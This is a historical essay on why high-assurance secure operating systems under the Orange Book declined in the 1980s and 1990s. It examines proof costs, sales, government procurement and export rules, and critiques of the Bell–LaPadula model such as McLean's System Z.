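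Even proving the design was laborious. Lemmas made up 61 per cent of the lines that LOCK's mathematicians wrote in Gypsy. These are intermediate results that the theorem prover needed but human readers mostly did not. Checking took so long that one mathematician used three computers at once to run three proofs. The team also had doubts about whether Gypsy's proof checking was sound, but the automated proofs were too long for anyone to check by hand. The team had more success with shorter proofs written for other mathematicians to read, like those in a journal, though a human reader might miss an error that a machine would catch.

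SCOMP's developers had similar trouble. Their tools were slow and could not fully process a complex specification, so they did much of the analysis by hand. An account quoted by MacKenzie and Pottinger calls this work "tedious".

Some of this expense came from government policy. The Center endorsed three sets of verification tools, and their developers had to convert each set to run on the Center's Multics computer. Walker, who had done more than anyone to set up the evaluation scheme, complained that the conversions used up everybody's energy while the rest of the world was moving to stand-alone machines. Better tools might have reduced the cost of proof considerably. LOCK staff who used newer tools on later projects found them far better, but by then most vendors had given up on the high evaluation classes.

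### SCOMP's buyers

Honeywell had the first A1 rating and for some time no competitor at that level, yet it sold fewer than 30 copies of the original SCOMP. It also estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge a product's market by at most 5 per cent over B3. B3 and A1 products had the same functions, so Honeywell was estimating how many more customers the additional evidence alone would attract.

Combining the estimate with LOCK's records shows how poor an investment A1 could be. Formal assurance added about 22 per cent to the cost of LOCK's other software work. Suppose that a B3 product costs C to develop and that its sales bring in M after the expense of making and selling each copy. If A1 adds 22 per cent to development and 5 per cent to sales, it pays for itself only when

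0.05M > 0.22C, or M > 4.4C.

The B3 version would therefore have to earn more than four times its development cost before the vendor had a commercial reason to seek A1. That figure is somewhat too high, because B3 already required a formal policy model, so some of the hours of formal work on LOCK would have been needed for B3 too. If only half of those hours were specific to A1, the product would still have to earn more than twice its development cost.

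Honeywell's 5 per cent was a forecast, but the company had more experience of selling an A1 product than anyone else. The sales figure is harder to interpret because, as Smith notes, the systems that completed A1 evaluations did not support the programming interfaces of more familiar operating systems. Customers might have turned down SCOMP because it would not run their existing programs, whatever its rating. A better test of demand would be an A1 system that ran ordinary commercial software, and Digital tried to build one.

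### The VAX security kernel

Digital conceived its VAX security kernel in 1981. VAX was its main line of computers, and thousands of organisations already had programs for it. Like KVM, the kernel was to run several virtual machines on one computer, each with one of Digital's standard operating systems and its own security level. This would let customers keep their existing programs while separating Secret from Unclassified work. Lipner described the project in a 1985 conference paper, and in the title he gave its aim as meeting the needs of "a commercial and government customer base".

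The team had a prototype by 1984 but did not begin testing at customers' sites until late 1989. By then the kernel had grown to roughly 50,000 program statements, less than half the size of LOCK's trusted base but far larger than MITRE's demonstration kernel of the 1970s, which had about 1,000 instructions.

Digital also had to protect the project from its own employees, since A1 was meant to guard against someone planting a hidden entry point during development. The team kept its development machine's processor and console in a locked cage, inside a laboratory that only team members could enter, using a key card, and did not connect the machine to the company's internal network. These precautions cost little compared with several years of engineers' salaries, but a team working on an ordinary product did not need them.

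Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990, only months after the customer tests had begun. The product still had several problems:

- The formal specification was unfinished, so the system was not ready to complete an A1 evaluation.
- The VAX models it ran on were ageing.
- It did not support Ethernet, the local network that many customers by then expected to use.
- Digital expected export rules to limit its sales abroad.

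Lipner blames the small market, but developers on the project believed there were buyers. The Charles Babbage Institute's *Oral history interview with Steven B. Lipner* (2012) describes him as a leader of Digital's A1 effort, so he was in a good position to know and had reason to want the effort to succeed. But he also had a decision to defend afterwards, and the developers had years of work to defend.

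The two views are compatible, because some agencies may have wanted the kernel badly but been too few to fund its completion. A belief that buyers exist is also much weaker evidence of demand than signed orders.

The timing makes Lipner's explanation more persuasive. By 1990 Digital could not recover what it had spent since 1981, so only future costs and sales should have affected the decision. If the company thought sales would not cover even the remaining work, it must have expected very few. But the remaining work was substantial, since Digital would have had to finish the specification and the evaluation, add Ethernet, and probably move the kernel to newer machines. Digital might also have cancelled a modestly profitable product to put its engineers on a more profitable one.

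The cancellation is therefore good evidence that a large vendor with an established customer base did not expect A1 to be profitable. Any of three problems could have reduced the expected sales that Lipner found too low. The missing Ethernet support fits the explanation from networks, and the export rules fit the one from government policy. The old hardware may have resulted from slow development, to which the A1 requirements may have contributed. A single cancelled project is not enough to determine which problem mattered most.

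The work may not have been a complete loss, since Smith writes that Digital's kernel ended up in at least one commercial product, the VAX 8800. However, his source is a personal communication, and he does not say how much of the kernel customers received or whether they used it.

### Proof or too few sales

Proof was not the main expense in LOCK, the one project with detailed records. The proofs and the covert-channel analysis took 3 per cent of its software labour. The lemmas arguably belong with the proofs, because they were written to make automatic checking work. If they took up the same share of the specification hours as they did of the Gypsy text, including them raises the total to about 20,000 hours, or 9 per cent of the software labour.

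These percentages don't reflect how few people could do the work. Smith points out that any high-technology area had plenty of experienced testers, and that beginners could be useful after limited training. But productive members of a formal assurance team usually had a graduate degree and an unusual aptitude for mathematics, and people who could lead such a team were very rare. A vendor that could afford the hours might therefore still have been unable to hire the team.

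High assurance probably also slowed ordinary programming. Programmers wrote LOCK's trusted base at 1.8 lines an hour, compared with about 4 lines an hour for the LOCK/ix kernel, which needed no formal analysis. If assurance caused the whole difference, it added about 36,000 of the hours listed as normal software work in Smith's table, nearly as many as the formal tasks took. The true figure is probably lower, because the LOCK/ix programmers started from an existing Unix kernel.

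The number of sales mattered much more than the cost of assurance. Suppose a company spent LOCK's $23 million on a commercial product and sold 30 copies, about as many as SCOMP. Each customer would have to pay about $767,000 for development alone. If every recorded hour cost the same, formal assurance accounted for about $3.5 million, so removing it would lower each customer's share to $650,000. Also removing the 36,000 hours that slower programming may have added would lower it to about $540,000. With 300 customers, each share would be about $77,000 with all the assurance included.

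These figures combine one project's costs with another's sales, and a vendor might have built its system for much less than LOCK cost. But whatever the total, as long as assurance made up less than half the cost of development, doubling the number of customers would have lowered the price more than eliminating assurance would have.

Cost and sales were linked, however. If formal work delayed a product until its hardware was old, it also reduced the number of customers, a loss that would not appear in labour records. Assurance may therefore have done more harm through lost sales than through its own expense. Even so, a faster A1 project would have needed far more customers than SCOMP ever had, and the buyers most likely to want multilevel security were government agencies.

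## What the government required and bought

Vendors of multilevel systems depended on what government agencies asked for in their tenders and what they then accepted. Two accounts of the agencies' behaviour are easily confused. One is that the people who ran and used government computers did not want high assurance, and the other is that they needed it but the government failed to require it. Stricter purchasing rules would have helped in the second case, but in the first they would mostly have produced exemptions. One way to tell the two apart is to check whether the office that was going to use the system weakened a requirement or someone else in the purchasing process did.

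### How a rating entered a tender

The Orange Book's classes were designed with procurement officers in mind. A MITRE report had proposed that developers choose their own requirements for each application. Schell objected that procurement officers knew how to specify a purchase but not how to compare competing technical ideas. Schaefer credits him with settling the dispute in favour of a short, ordered scale and a list of rated products.

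Turning a class into a contract took several steps. Johnson (1994), in *A Guide to Procurement of Single and Connected Systems*, described them for the NCSC:

1. The official who would later approve the system for operation worked out the minimum class under a Defense Department directive. The class depended mainly on how sensitive the data was and which clearances the users held.
2. The office buying the system copied the Orange Book's requirements for that class into the request for proposals, the document that invites bids. Features such as audit records went into the technical specification, and assurance tasks such as covert-channel analysis went into the statement of work.
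3. Companies could offer products from the Evaluated Products List, unlisted products, or systems they had yet to build.
4. The buyers compared the bids. A listed product came with finished tests and documents, so it reduced cost and risk, which normally counted heavily in the choice.

The buying office could not simply demand a listed product. The list was short and the government controlled entry to it, so this would have discriminated against other vendors. Johnson warned that the office could not even write "a B2 system is required", because only a product that NSA had evaluated could be called B2. The rules he cited included the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984. If the office broke them, another company could protest and the government might have to cancel the award.

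A vendor that had spent years earning a B2 rating could therefore lose to a company that only promised to meet the same requirements. That company still had to satisfy the buyer's certifiers, although Johnson thought they generally lacked the expertise of NSA's evaluators. The rating gave its holder an advantage in the scoring, but a smaller one if certifiers were lenient with other vendors.

This guidance also came late. The first volume of the series dates from December 1992. Johnson delivered his draft in March 1993, and the NCSC published it in July 1994. He wrote that there was a "void of acquisition guidance" on computer security. In the 1980s, when vendors were deciding whether to build high-assurance systems, buyers mostly had to work from the Orange Book itself, which mixed specifications, tasks and documents in an order that did not suit a tender.

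### Requirements that did not survive

Schaefer recalls an Air Force tender for a B2 "or equivalent" operating system, issued when Multics was the B2 product on the list. The procurement officer learned that essentially nothing else could comply in the time allowed, so he declared the requirement anticompetitive and refused to permit it. This case supports the account that government was at fault.

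The officer's reasoning would also have hurt the first vendor to reach a class. Agencies could not safely require the class until a competitor had reached it too, and the competitor had little reason to try until agencies required it. In late October 1990, NSA counted one product rated A1, none rated B3 and two rated B2, one of which was a local-network product. Only two listed operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, could have met a B2 requirement, and only SCOMP could have met a B3 or A1 requirement, so a purchasing officer could have raised much the same objection to a tender at any of these classes.

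Agencies dropped other requirements after companies had seen them. A participant told MacKenzie and Pottinger that requests for proposals would imply strong security requirements, which were then "waived, watered down". *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, another chapter of the National Academies' 1991 committee report, says that the Air Force's computer purchasing command dropped a requirement that personal computers meet C2, a low rating, because no conforming systems were available. Vendors sometimes used the comment period of a tender to argue that strong security requirements limited competition. Agencies short of money might list security as an option that did not count in the scoring, and vendors concluded that the agencies were not serious about it.

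The committee also collected 30 requests for proposals from 1989, ten from defence organisations and twenty from civil agencies. Five of the 30 stated no security requirements. Five of the ten defence requests cited government security standards, but only two named an Orange Book class. Six of the 30 requests specified auditing, though it is a basic C2 feature. The sample is small, the committee did not explain how it chose the requests, and some of the purchases may have needed little protection. But if defence organisations had commonly required high assurance, more of their ten requests would probably have named a class.

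Agencies that nominally required rated products often bought unrated ones. In February 1990 Sybase released the Secure Server, a multilevel database system that it had been developing since 1985 and had designed for B1. The NCSC could not yet rate it, because the database version of the criteria was still under review. The Air Force adopted it anyway for a system that the Military Airlift Command used to control airlift worldwide, and expected to run it for about a year before the NCSC published any evaluation. The command, whose mixed traffic had helped to start the research on multilevel security twenty years earlier, still wanted security labels but was willing to rely on the vendor's claims about them. The committee remarked that vendors had little incentive to seek ratings when the lack of one had not noticeably hurt their sales.

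Before the Defense Department adopted the Orange Book as its standard in December 1985, more than one agency wanted to make it optional. According to Schaefer, they argued that there was "no validated computer security threat" and therefore no reason to pay for costly defences. The lack of a validated threat was weak evidence of safety, since the owners of a computer that keeps no audit records have little chance of noticing an intruder. Assistant Secretary of Defense Donald Latham signed the standard despite the objections, but a standard for rating products did not oblige reluctant agencies to buy highly rated ones.

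Schaefer and his colleagues also could not persuade the NCSC's director or most of its office chiefs to use any commercial product on the list, including the Center's own Multics machine. (He also mentions Windows NT during the "C2 by '92" drive, but Microsoft did not release Windows NT until 1993, so he has probably confused the product or the period.) These managers knew more about the threat than most buyers, so their refusal is good evidence that users did not want the products. It is weaker evidence that users did not want assurance, because Schaefer connects the resistance with awkward interfaces and confusing access rules.

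Other buyers asked for higher ratings than they needed. Many tenders and development contracts specified A1, and at least one specified A2, which was not in the published Orange Book, so that the system would not become obsolete. Often B1 would have been enough, because the computer was going to a closed site where every user had clearance for almost everything on it. Customers wanted the best system money could buy, and the Center's staff had to argue for lower ratings. Schaefer remembers that the list had nothing above B2 at the time. If he is right, these tenders date from 1985 or earlier, because SCOMP had its A1 rating by then.

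A vendor that counted such tenders would have overestimated the market for A1. An agency that didn't need A1 lost nothing by relaxing the requirement once it saw which products were available. Some of the waivers that vendors complained about may therefore have removed requirements that should never have been in the tender. The Multics dispute is the only case here in which an office clearly asked for a high class and another official overruled it. The only account of it is Schaefer's, which gives no date, so we can't use it to estimate how many sales vendors lost this way.

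### The policy behind "C2 by '92"

The government eventually set a minimum. On 15 July 1987 the National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee, which Latham chaired, issued its *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection*, which became known by the slogan "C2 by '92". The policy applied to executive-branch departments and agencies and to contractors who processed their classified or sensitive unclassified information. It covered any system with more than one user if those users were not all authorised to use all of that information. Most civil agencies hold some sensitive records, so the policy reached much further than Lipner suggests when he describes it as a rule for agencies that processed national security information.

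Agencies had five years to provide C2-level protection, which included logins, audit records, access controls and safeguards against object reuse. A risk assessment might show a need for more protection, but the policy did not specify when an agency had to meet B2 or A1.

It did not mention the Evaluated Products List either. An agency could comply by installing an unrated system with the right features, or by adding those features to a system it already owned. Vendors had reason to seek a rating only if buyers treated it as the easiest proof of compliance.

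Exceptions were easy to justify. An agency could claim one if better hardware or software would be prohibitively expensive or technically unsound, or would keep it from meeting its operational needs on time. The agency's own approving authority granted the exception after recording the harm it expected and what it would do instead. Agency heads were responsible for carrying out the policy and were supposed to keep reducing the need for exceptions. NTISSC required no reports to an outside body and set no penalties.

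A determined agency head could still have used the policy to insist on C2, and a written exception is harder to obtain than an informal waiver. But an agency that did not want to spend the money could approve its own exception.

### Whether the mandate raised C2 ratings

The National Academies committee reported a widespread belief that the policy had stimulated production of C2 systems, and Lipner sees signs in his yearly counts that the policy worked. Grouping those counts around the five-year deadline makes the connection to the policy less obvious.

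| Years | C2 ratings | B1 ratings | C2 per year | B1 per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–1987 | 7 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 1988–1992 | 7 | 9 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 1993–1998 | 18 | 19 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

C2 ratings became slightly less frequent in the years when agencies were supposed to be moving to C2, then increased after the deadline. Evaluation delays may explain part of this, because a product submitted in 1991 might not have been rated until 1993 or later. The NCSC's capacity also mattered, because around 1990 it was completing about five evaluations a year and moving from mainly C-class to mainly B-class products. It might therefore have rated few C2 systems however many vendors applied.

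The growth in B1 ratings is harder to attribute to the policy. A B1 product also satisfied a C2 requirement, so some vendors may have chosen B1 partly to comply. But a vendor that cared only about complying could have saved money by stopping at C2. The number of B1 ratings grew from zero to slightly more than the number of C2 ratings, even though no comparable government-wide rule required B1. This suggests that vendors also had other reasons to seek ratings.

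Lipner explains the policy's apparent success differently. Most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, so an agency could hardly buy a commercial operating system that had not been evaluated. Demand for C2 "worked by default" because agencies complied without having to choose security over anything else. This explains how agencies obtained C2 systems better than it explains why vendors sought the ratings. At least five C2 ratings came before the policy, so some vendors did not need it as a reason to seek one, but others may have done so only because they expected federal customers to ask for it.

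There is separate evidence that regulation could increase sales of security software. Datapro, a market research firm, observed that most sales of access-control packages for IBM mainframes were to organisations that federal or state regulations required to install security controls. But these packages were add-ons, so buyers could keep the computers and programs they already had.

The policy probably helped make C2 a routine expense of selling to the government, but the counts alone cannot prove it, and they are a poor guide to what a B2 or A1 mandate would have done. A vendor could often reach C2 by improving a product it already sold on the general market, while B2 usually required a new design. IBM told the committee that it planned to bring its major operating systems up to B1 but was reluctant to go higher. The Air Force asked for C2 personal computers before vendors could supply them,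 then dropped the requirement. An agency asking for B3 in 1990 would have had only one choice, SCOMP.

The slogan may also have resulted partly from the decline. Lipner suggests that the NCSC turned to C2 in the late 1980s because so few products had earned high ratings, or because so few had earned any rating. The shift therefore cannot explain the earlier shortage. It could have discouraged vendors from starting again, since the office that had promoted B2 and above was now campaigning for a much easier rating.

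### Export controls

Federal export rules gave vendors a reason to avoid the top two classes, B3 and A1. The government reviewed each foreign sale of a system that had, or could have earned, either rating, and considered the particular customer and use. The review also applied to technical documents about such systems, including conference papers. Products at B2 and below did not need this review.

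In the three years before the National Academies committee wrote its report, the government reviewed an average of 15 applications a year and granted all of them. About half concerned American vendors that wanted to send technical data to their own subsidiaries. These figures suggest that the rules blocked very little, but they don't count any vendors that avoided B3 so they wouldn't have to apply.

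Export controls gave vendors good reason to avoid B3. Major computer companies often made half or more of their sales abroad. If a company raised its main operating system to B3, the whole computer could move from a routine Commerce Department licence to the State Department's procedure for munitions. Even when approval was certain, the licence could come too late for the customer. Multinational companies might also refuse to buy a product for their American offices if they could not use it everywhere else. Digital expected the rules to interfere with sales of its VAX kernel even to close NATO allies.

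The controls also covered verification tools, which vendors could export only if governments had informal agreements to monitor their installation and use. Walker complained to NSA that restricting who could see or use the tools was holding back the technology it was supposed to promote. The committee concluded that a B3 or A1 rating did not by itself make a product military-critical, partly because the criteria were public.

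Export controls do not explain why so few vendors reached even B2, the highest class they could sell abroad without this review. If the controls had been the main obstacle, vendors should have gathered at B2, but most stopped at B1 or below, and B2 received fewer ratings than B3 and A1 combined. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system for personal computers in the mid-1980s, then gave it to Trusted Information Systems instead of continuing to market it. The review at B3 cannot have directly hindered sales of that product. Export controls were in force early enough to have influenced Digital's decision in 1990, and they may have kept other companies from trying for B3.

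### Reorganisations, budget cuts and commercial products

Several of the other policy changes sometimes blamed for the decline came too late to have caused it. The table compares their dates with 1990, when Digital cancelled its kernel and new projects aimed at B2 or above had largely stopped.

| Change | Date | Timing relative to 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition in Contracting Act | 1984 | Before |
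| NSA merges its computer and communications security work | 1985 | Before |
| "C2 by '92" policy | July 1987, with a deadline in July 1992 | Before, with a later deadline |
| Export review of B3 and A1 systems | In force by the late 1980s | Before |
| NSA absorbs the NCSC's research and evaluation work | 1990 | Same year |
| Defence cuts after the Soviet collapse | From the early 1990s | After |
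| NCSC's procurement guides | December 1992 to 1994 | After |

The two NSA reorganisations undid a compromise from the Center's founding. Walker had wanted a computer security center at the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe an August 1980 meeting at which NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, pounded his desk and threatened to go to the President to prevent this. Inman then offered to accept a center inside NSA, which he had already arranged privately with Walker's superior. Walker insisted on keeping it apart from the agency's communications security staff. That staff was used to giving manufacturers detailed instructions and demanding secrecy, while the new center would have to persuade companies to put security into products they sold to anyone.

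The 1982 directive that formally established the Center called it "a separate and unique entity within the NSA". Only three years later, NSA merged its computer security and communications security work, and in 1990 it also integrated the Center's research and evaluation functions with communications security.

The 1985 merger came early enough to have discouraged vendors, but MacKenzie and Pottinger do not name any that left because of it, and Digital continued its project for another five years. The 1990 change is a less likely cause, since the Center had already turned its attention to C2. The National Academies committee thought the change made the future of evaluations uncertain, but the Center issued 17 ratings across all classes in 1994, up from four in 1990. Losing its autonomy may still have made the Center less willing to argue for high assurance.

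The end of the Cold War came too late to explain the lack of new projects. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, more than a year after Digital cancelled its project. MacKenzie and Pottinger connect the cuts that followed with a search for cheaper commercial products, but they give no budget figures and do not regard the end of the Cold War as the only cause. In 1990, companies may already have expected some cuts, but Digital did not include them in its published reasons for cancelling.

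Since the late 1970s, Walker's strategy had depended on buying commercial products, on the assumption that vendors would add strong security to the products they sold to everyone. In the 1990s, however, the armed forces increasingly accepted commercial products without that security. By 1996 they were making growing use of Windows NT, whose C2 rating then applied only to stand-alone machines with their floppy drives disabled.

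Budget cuts and this new tolerance are more plausible as reasons high assurance did not recover. Vendors kept finishing or updating older systems until 1995, but earned only one more rating at B2 or above in the next three years.

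## Whether the security model fitted its users

Stricter purchasing rules could have helped only if the products suited the people who had to use them. The higher Orange Book classes relied on the Bell–LaPadula model, whose rules against reading up and writing down keep secrets from spreading. Critics complained that the model guarded against the wrong danger, that its rules got in the way of ordinary work, and that proofs based on it left out part of the system. Different buyers would have had different objections. A bank might refuse even a perfectly proved system because it had no use for the rules, while an intelligence agency that wanted the rules might refuse a system that made printing difficult.

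### The print spooler and the file lock

The rules could not bind every program on a shared computer. MacKenzie and Pottinger give the example of a print spooler, which collects users' documents and sends them to the printers. To read a Top Secret document, the spooler must run at Top Secret. The rule against writing to a lower level then prevents it from queuing a Secret or Unclassified document for a printer at that level. Designers could build a separate printing path for each level, or exempt one spooler from the rule and rely on it never to mix the levels. Designers called an exempt program a trusted subject, and they found that multilevel time-sharing systems needed some. Backup programs and network interfaces also needed exemptions.

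An exemption makes the proof harder. Analysts do not need to examine ordinary programs, because the kernel restricts them, but they have to study the spooler itself and prove that it never sends Top Secret text to a lower queue, even under attack. SCOMP's kernel had about 10,000 lines of code and the trusted software outside it had about 10,000 more, so about half the code that had to be correct was outside the small core that was supposed to make analysis manageable.

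In the formal version of the model, the rule against writing data to a lower classification level applies only to a chosen set of subjects, S′, and every subject outside S′ is trusted. If S′ is empty, any system satisfies the rule. A proof that a system obeys the rule therefore shows little about its security until someone has examined the trusted subjects.

Covert channels defeat the rules without any exemption. Suppose the airlift computer holds its Unclassified flight schedule in a file. A program running at Secret may read the schedule, and an uncleared clerk's program may both read it and write to it. The operating system locks the file while anyone is reading, so that nobody changes it halfway through. If an attacker has hidden extra code in the Secret program, that code can send the clerk a Secret mission order one binary digit at a time:

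1. At an agreed moment, the Secret program opens the schedule to send a 1, or leaves it alone to send a 0.
2. The clerk's program tries to write to the schedule.
3. If the system refuses, the clerk's program records a 1. If the write succeeds, it records a 0.
4. The programs repeat this until the clerk has the whole order.

Neither program breaks a rule, because the Secret program only reads a file below its level and the clerk's program only writes at its own. The information passes through the lock, which designers would not normally treat as an object with a level. A proof that the kernel enforces Bell–LaPadula can therefore be correct even though the leak exists.

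If designers instead label the lock Unclassified, the Secret program may not set it, so the clerk can change the schedule while the Secret program is reading it. Programs can also signal through timing, for instance by keeping the processor busy until a particular moment. Designers could block many channels by giving each user what appeared to be a private copy of a shared resource, but this often slowed the machine badly. KVM's developers concluded that the best they could do was reduce the channels to "acceptable bandwidths". Deciding how much leakage was acceptable required judgement, because no proof could settle it.

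Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer of the research institute SRI proposed a definition in 1982, called noninterference, that covers such leaks. Secret users do not interfere with uncleared users if nothing the Secret users do changes what the uncleared users can see. The file lock fails this test, because opening the schedule changes the result of the clerk's attempt to write. LOCK was the first real system to use noninterference. C. T. Sennett later objected that noninterference led to even more rigid controls and so worsened the conflict between security and usefulness.

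### System Z

Trusted subjects and covert channels lay outside the model's rules. John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory argued that the model's definition of security was itself inadequate. He first criticized the Basic Security Theorem, which Bell and LaPadula had proved. Roughly, under this theorem, a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and no step adds or keeps a forbidden access. Some people treated the theorem as a reason to trust systems built on the model.

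In *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985), McLean reversed the rule on writing, as Schaefer had challenged him to do. Under the reversed rule, a user could write only to files at or below the user's own level, so a program could copy a Secret document into a public file. McLean proved the same theorem for this rule. Since the proof works for almost any definition of a secure state, it is no evidence that Bell and LaPadula had chosen a good one.

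McLean presented a more damaging example, System Z, to an electronic discussion forum in June 1986. MacKenzie and Pottinger date it to 1985, but the paper they cite contains only the reversed rule. McLean (1987), in *Reasoning About Security Models*, set out the argument in full. In simplified form it runs:

1. A state is secure if every current access obeys the rules on reading and writing and appears in a table of permissions.
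2. A system is secure if every state it can reach is secure.
3. System Z starts in a secure state and can do only one thing. When anyone asks for access to anything, it lowers every user, program and file to the lowest level, enters the permission in the table, and grants the request.
4. All levels are now equal, so L(s) ≥ L(o) and L(o) ≥ L(s) both hold, and the access breaks no rule. The new state is secure.
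5. The same reasoning applies to every later request, so System Z is secure by definition.
6. But anyone can read anything. The definition must be missing something.

On the airlift computer, the clerk would ask for the mission order, the system would relabel it Unclassified, and the clerk would read it. The model restricts access at each moment but not how levels may change from one moment to the next. McLean concluded that a definition of security has to cover changes as well as states.

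Some defenders replied that the model implicitly included the tranquility principle, which forbids changing the level of an object in use. McLean answered that the 1976 version of the model did not mention the principle and that one of that version's rules violated it. He also thought that a model with no exceptions to tranquility would be too restrictive to be practical. Other defenders said that the detailed rules Bell and LaPadula had written for Multics were part of the definition, but the pair had called those rules "one specific solution". A third group thought the criticism did not matter because the model was only a framework for describing systems. McLean pointed out that the Orange Book treated it as much more, stating that the rule on writing was sufficient to stop Trojan horses, which are programs with a hidden harmful function.

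Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, defended the model he had helped to create. He compared it with Newton's theory of gravitation, which is useful although it leaves out a great deal. The model defined security by three properties, covering clearances, individual permissions and the flow of information to lower levels, and was never meant to capture everything people mean by the word. Bell argued that a system's designers should decide whether it can downgrade all its files. An organisation might want this when it declassifies an old archive, for example. Designers who did not want it could prevent it by adding tranquility, which Bell said an earlier volume of the model had included.

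Bell's reply is a better defence of the model than of the Orange Book's use of it. System Z was a thought experiment, not a flaw found in SCOMP or another rated product. An evaluator who read its single rule would have rejected it at once, but on the basis of judgement rather than the proof of conformity to the model. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, a draft written in the same month that System Z appeared, restated the model because he thought earlier discussion had not been exact enough. Specialists still disagreed about what the model contained thirteen years after its first publication. The NCSC's *A Guide to Understanding Security Modeling in Trusted Systems* (1992) listed demonstrating a model's relevance as a separate step from demonstrating its consistency and correctness, but by then vendors were no longer starting new high-assurance systems.

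McLean was not satisfied with his own repair either, because it let a system lower a file's level whenever nobody was using the file, which could cause a leak. He suggested that there might be no single concept of security to define, and that researchers should instead work out what security meant for each application. He and his colleagues Carl Landwehr and Constance Heitmeyer had already done this for military message systems. Their model included special roles, such as a person authorised to downgrade messages.

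### The Military Message Experiment

The Military Message Experiment, a trial described in a Naval Research Laboratory report, offers some evidence on whether officers could work with a system day to day, which formal argument cannot show. The Navy, the Pentagon's research agency and the Commander-in-Chief, Pacific (CINCPAC) ran it jointly to find out whether a message system designed around its users would be useful to the military, and which features it should have.

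The experimental phase ran from June 1977 to September 1979 at Camp Smith in Hawaii, according to MITRE's *MME Final Report*. MITRE trained the participants, who belonged to CINCPAC's Operations Directorate. They used a message service called SIGMA on a PDP-10 time-sharing computer that was housed in a Top Secret facility and connected to the military's message network. The plan called for about 24 display terminals and seven printers.

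The system delivered messages to the responsible officers faster and with less effort than the manual procedures had. Officers could find a wider range of information and had more control over which messages they read. The system was less useful for the initial review of incoming messages and for handling outgoing ones.

These results are only indirect evidence about multilevel security. A strict rule against writing down would obstruct an officer most when he sends messages, since he may want to answer a Secret message with an Unclassified one. But software for drafting messages can be awkward for many other reasons. To isolate the effect of the security rules, the sponsors would have had to compare versions of the system with and without mandatory controls, and CINCPAC had only one installation. The *SIGMA Final Report* also traces the project to a need, recognised in 1968, for better communications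 at Camp Smith. The officers' approval therefore shows that they wanted faster messages, but not that they would have accepted mandatory controls to get them.

The trial also took place at one headquarters, with trained users, several years before the Orange Book. It is most useful here as a reason to interpret sales figures cautiously, because military users could welcome a new computer system for reasons unrelated to its security, and presumably could reject one for such reasons too.

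### What a bank needs to prevent

Banks have a different problem from CINCPAC's. In a 1987 paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, David Clark and David Wilson argued that businesses chiefly need integrity, meaning that nobody can change data improperly, whether by fraud or by mistake. Businesses also have secrets, but a leaked account balance usually does a bank less harm than a false one.

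Suppose a clerk has to transfer $10,000 from account A to account B. Under Bell–LaPadula, a clerk working at the level of the account records may read and change them. If the clerk adds $10,000 to B and takes nothing from A, the rules don't prevent the fraud, because no information has reached anyone without clearance.

Clark and Wilson proposed two safeguards that banks had long used in paper bookkeeping. The first, the well-formed transaction, meant that clerks could change accounts only through approved programs. A transfer program, for example, takes from one account exactly what it adds to another, so their total stays the same. Under the second, separation of duty, one clerk enters the transfer and another approves it, so a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice. The computer must therefore record which people may run which programs on which data, and labels on the clerk and the file do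 not contain enough information for this. Somebody also has to certify that the transfer program does what it should, much as evaluators had to examine the print spooler.

The Orange Book deliberately left out most requirements for integrity, the protection of data against improper changes. *A Stab at A2 Criteria*, which Jelen wrote for an NSA journal with a co-author whose name the agency withheld, explains why. The Defense Department had a clear, familiar policy on who could see classified documents but no comparable policy on who could change data. Many specialists considered integrity less important than secrecy, and it was harder to define. Even A1 therefore required protection against improper changes only as far as needed to prevent disclosure.

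Supporters of mandatory controls had a reply to the commercial objection, and Lipner had proposed a version of it in 1982, five years before Clark and Wilson wrote. He showed how a company could use the military rules to keep programmers away from live data and stop ordinary users from altering programs. The trick is to use categories that describe kinds of work. A simplified version has these labels, all at the same level:

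| Person or file | Categories |
|---|---|
| Bank clerk | Production programs, production data |
| Programmer | Development, software tools |
| Transfer program in daily use | Production programs |
| Account records | Production programs, production data |

The clerk's categories include those of the transfer program, so she may read and run it. She may not alter it, because she may write only to files whose categories include all of hers. She may read and write the account records. The programmer may not read the records or the program in daily use, because he lacks the production categories. He may not change either one, because neither has the development category he holds. To install a new version of the transfer program, the bank needs a trusted person to move it from development to production.

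This protects the integrity of programs well, and it weakens the claim that mandatory controls were useless to business. It does less for the transfer itself, because the labels do not distinguish entering a transfer from approving it. Adding a category for each job would help if the same people always did the same job, but in a small office a clerk might enter one transfer and approve another. The bank needs a rule that nobody may approve a transfer they entered, and fixed labels cannot express it. Companies could add the missing checks to their banking software, but then much of the protection they cared about would come from programs outside the rated system.

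Jelen suggested a compromise for a future class, A2, in which systems would carry trust labels showing how reliable their data was, and each vendor would choose and enforce its own integrity policy. The proposal dates from 1988 or later, too late to influence the vendors who had designed high-assurance systems earlier in the decade.

### Proving the design but not the program

Class A2 had begun as a plan to prove more of the system. Nibaldi's 1979 criteria distinguished their three highest levels largely by the kind of proof. The lowest of the three required a design proof, the next extended the proof to the source code, and the highest extended the analysis to the code the machine runs. Nibaldi also wanted proof about the hardware eventually, but did not expect it to be possible in the 1980s.

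Progress was slower than she and others had hoped. SRI began designing the Provably Secure Operating System in 1973 and produced a 400-page specification. By 1980 its developers were suggesting that the initials might stand for "potentially secure operating system", because they had designed it so that someone could prove it secure later. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, proved between 35 and 40 per cent of a kernel and never finished the rest.

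According to Jelen, the Orange Book also included a requirement only if at least three worked examples of the technique existed, because it would have been unfair to ask a vendor to do research in order to sell a product. Code proof for a whole kernel did not meet that standard. The plan was to add A2 once the technique had matured, but this never happened. Jelen's later version asked for a mixture of formal and informal evidence about the source code, and for cleared staff working in a secure building. He expected the government to pay much of the development cost of the first products because so few customers would want them.

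A1 therefore required verification only of the design. Robert Boyer and J. Moore, whose theorem prover SRI had used in its early work, objected in 1985 that nobody should trust a program merely because someone had verified its design. They particularly distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code and an unrelated team wrote the specification, and they called the practice a "travesty of mathematical proof".

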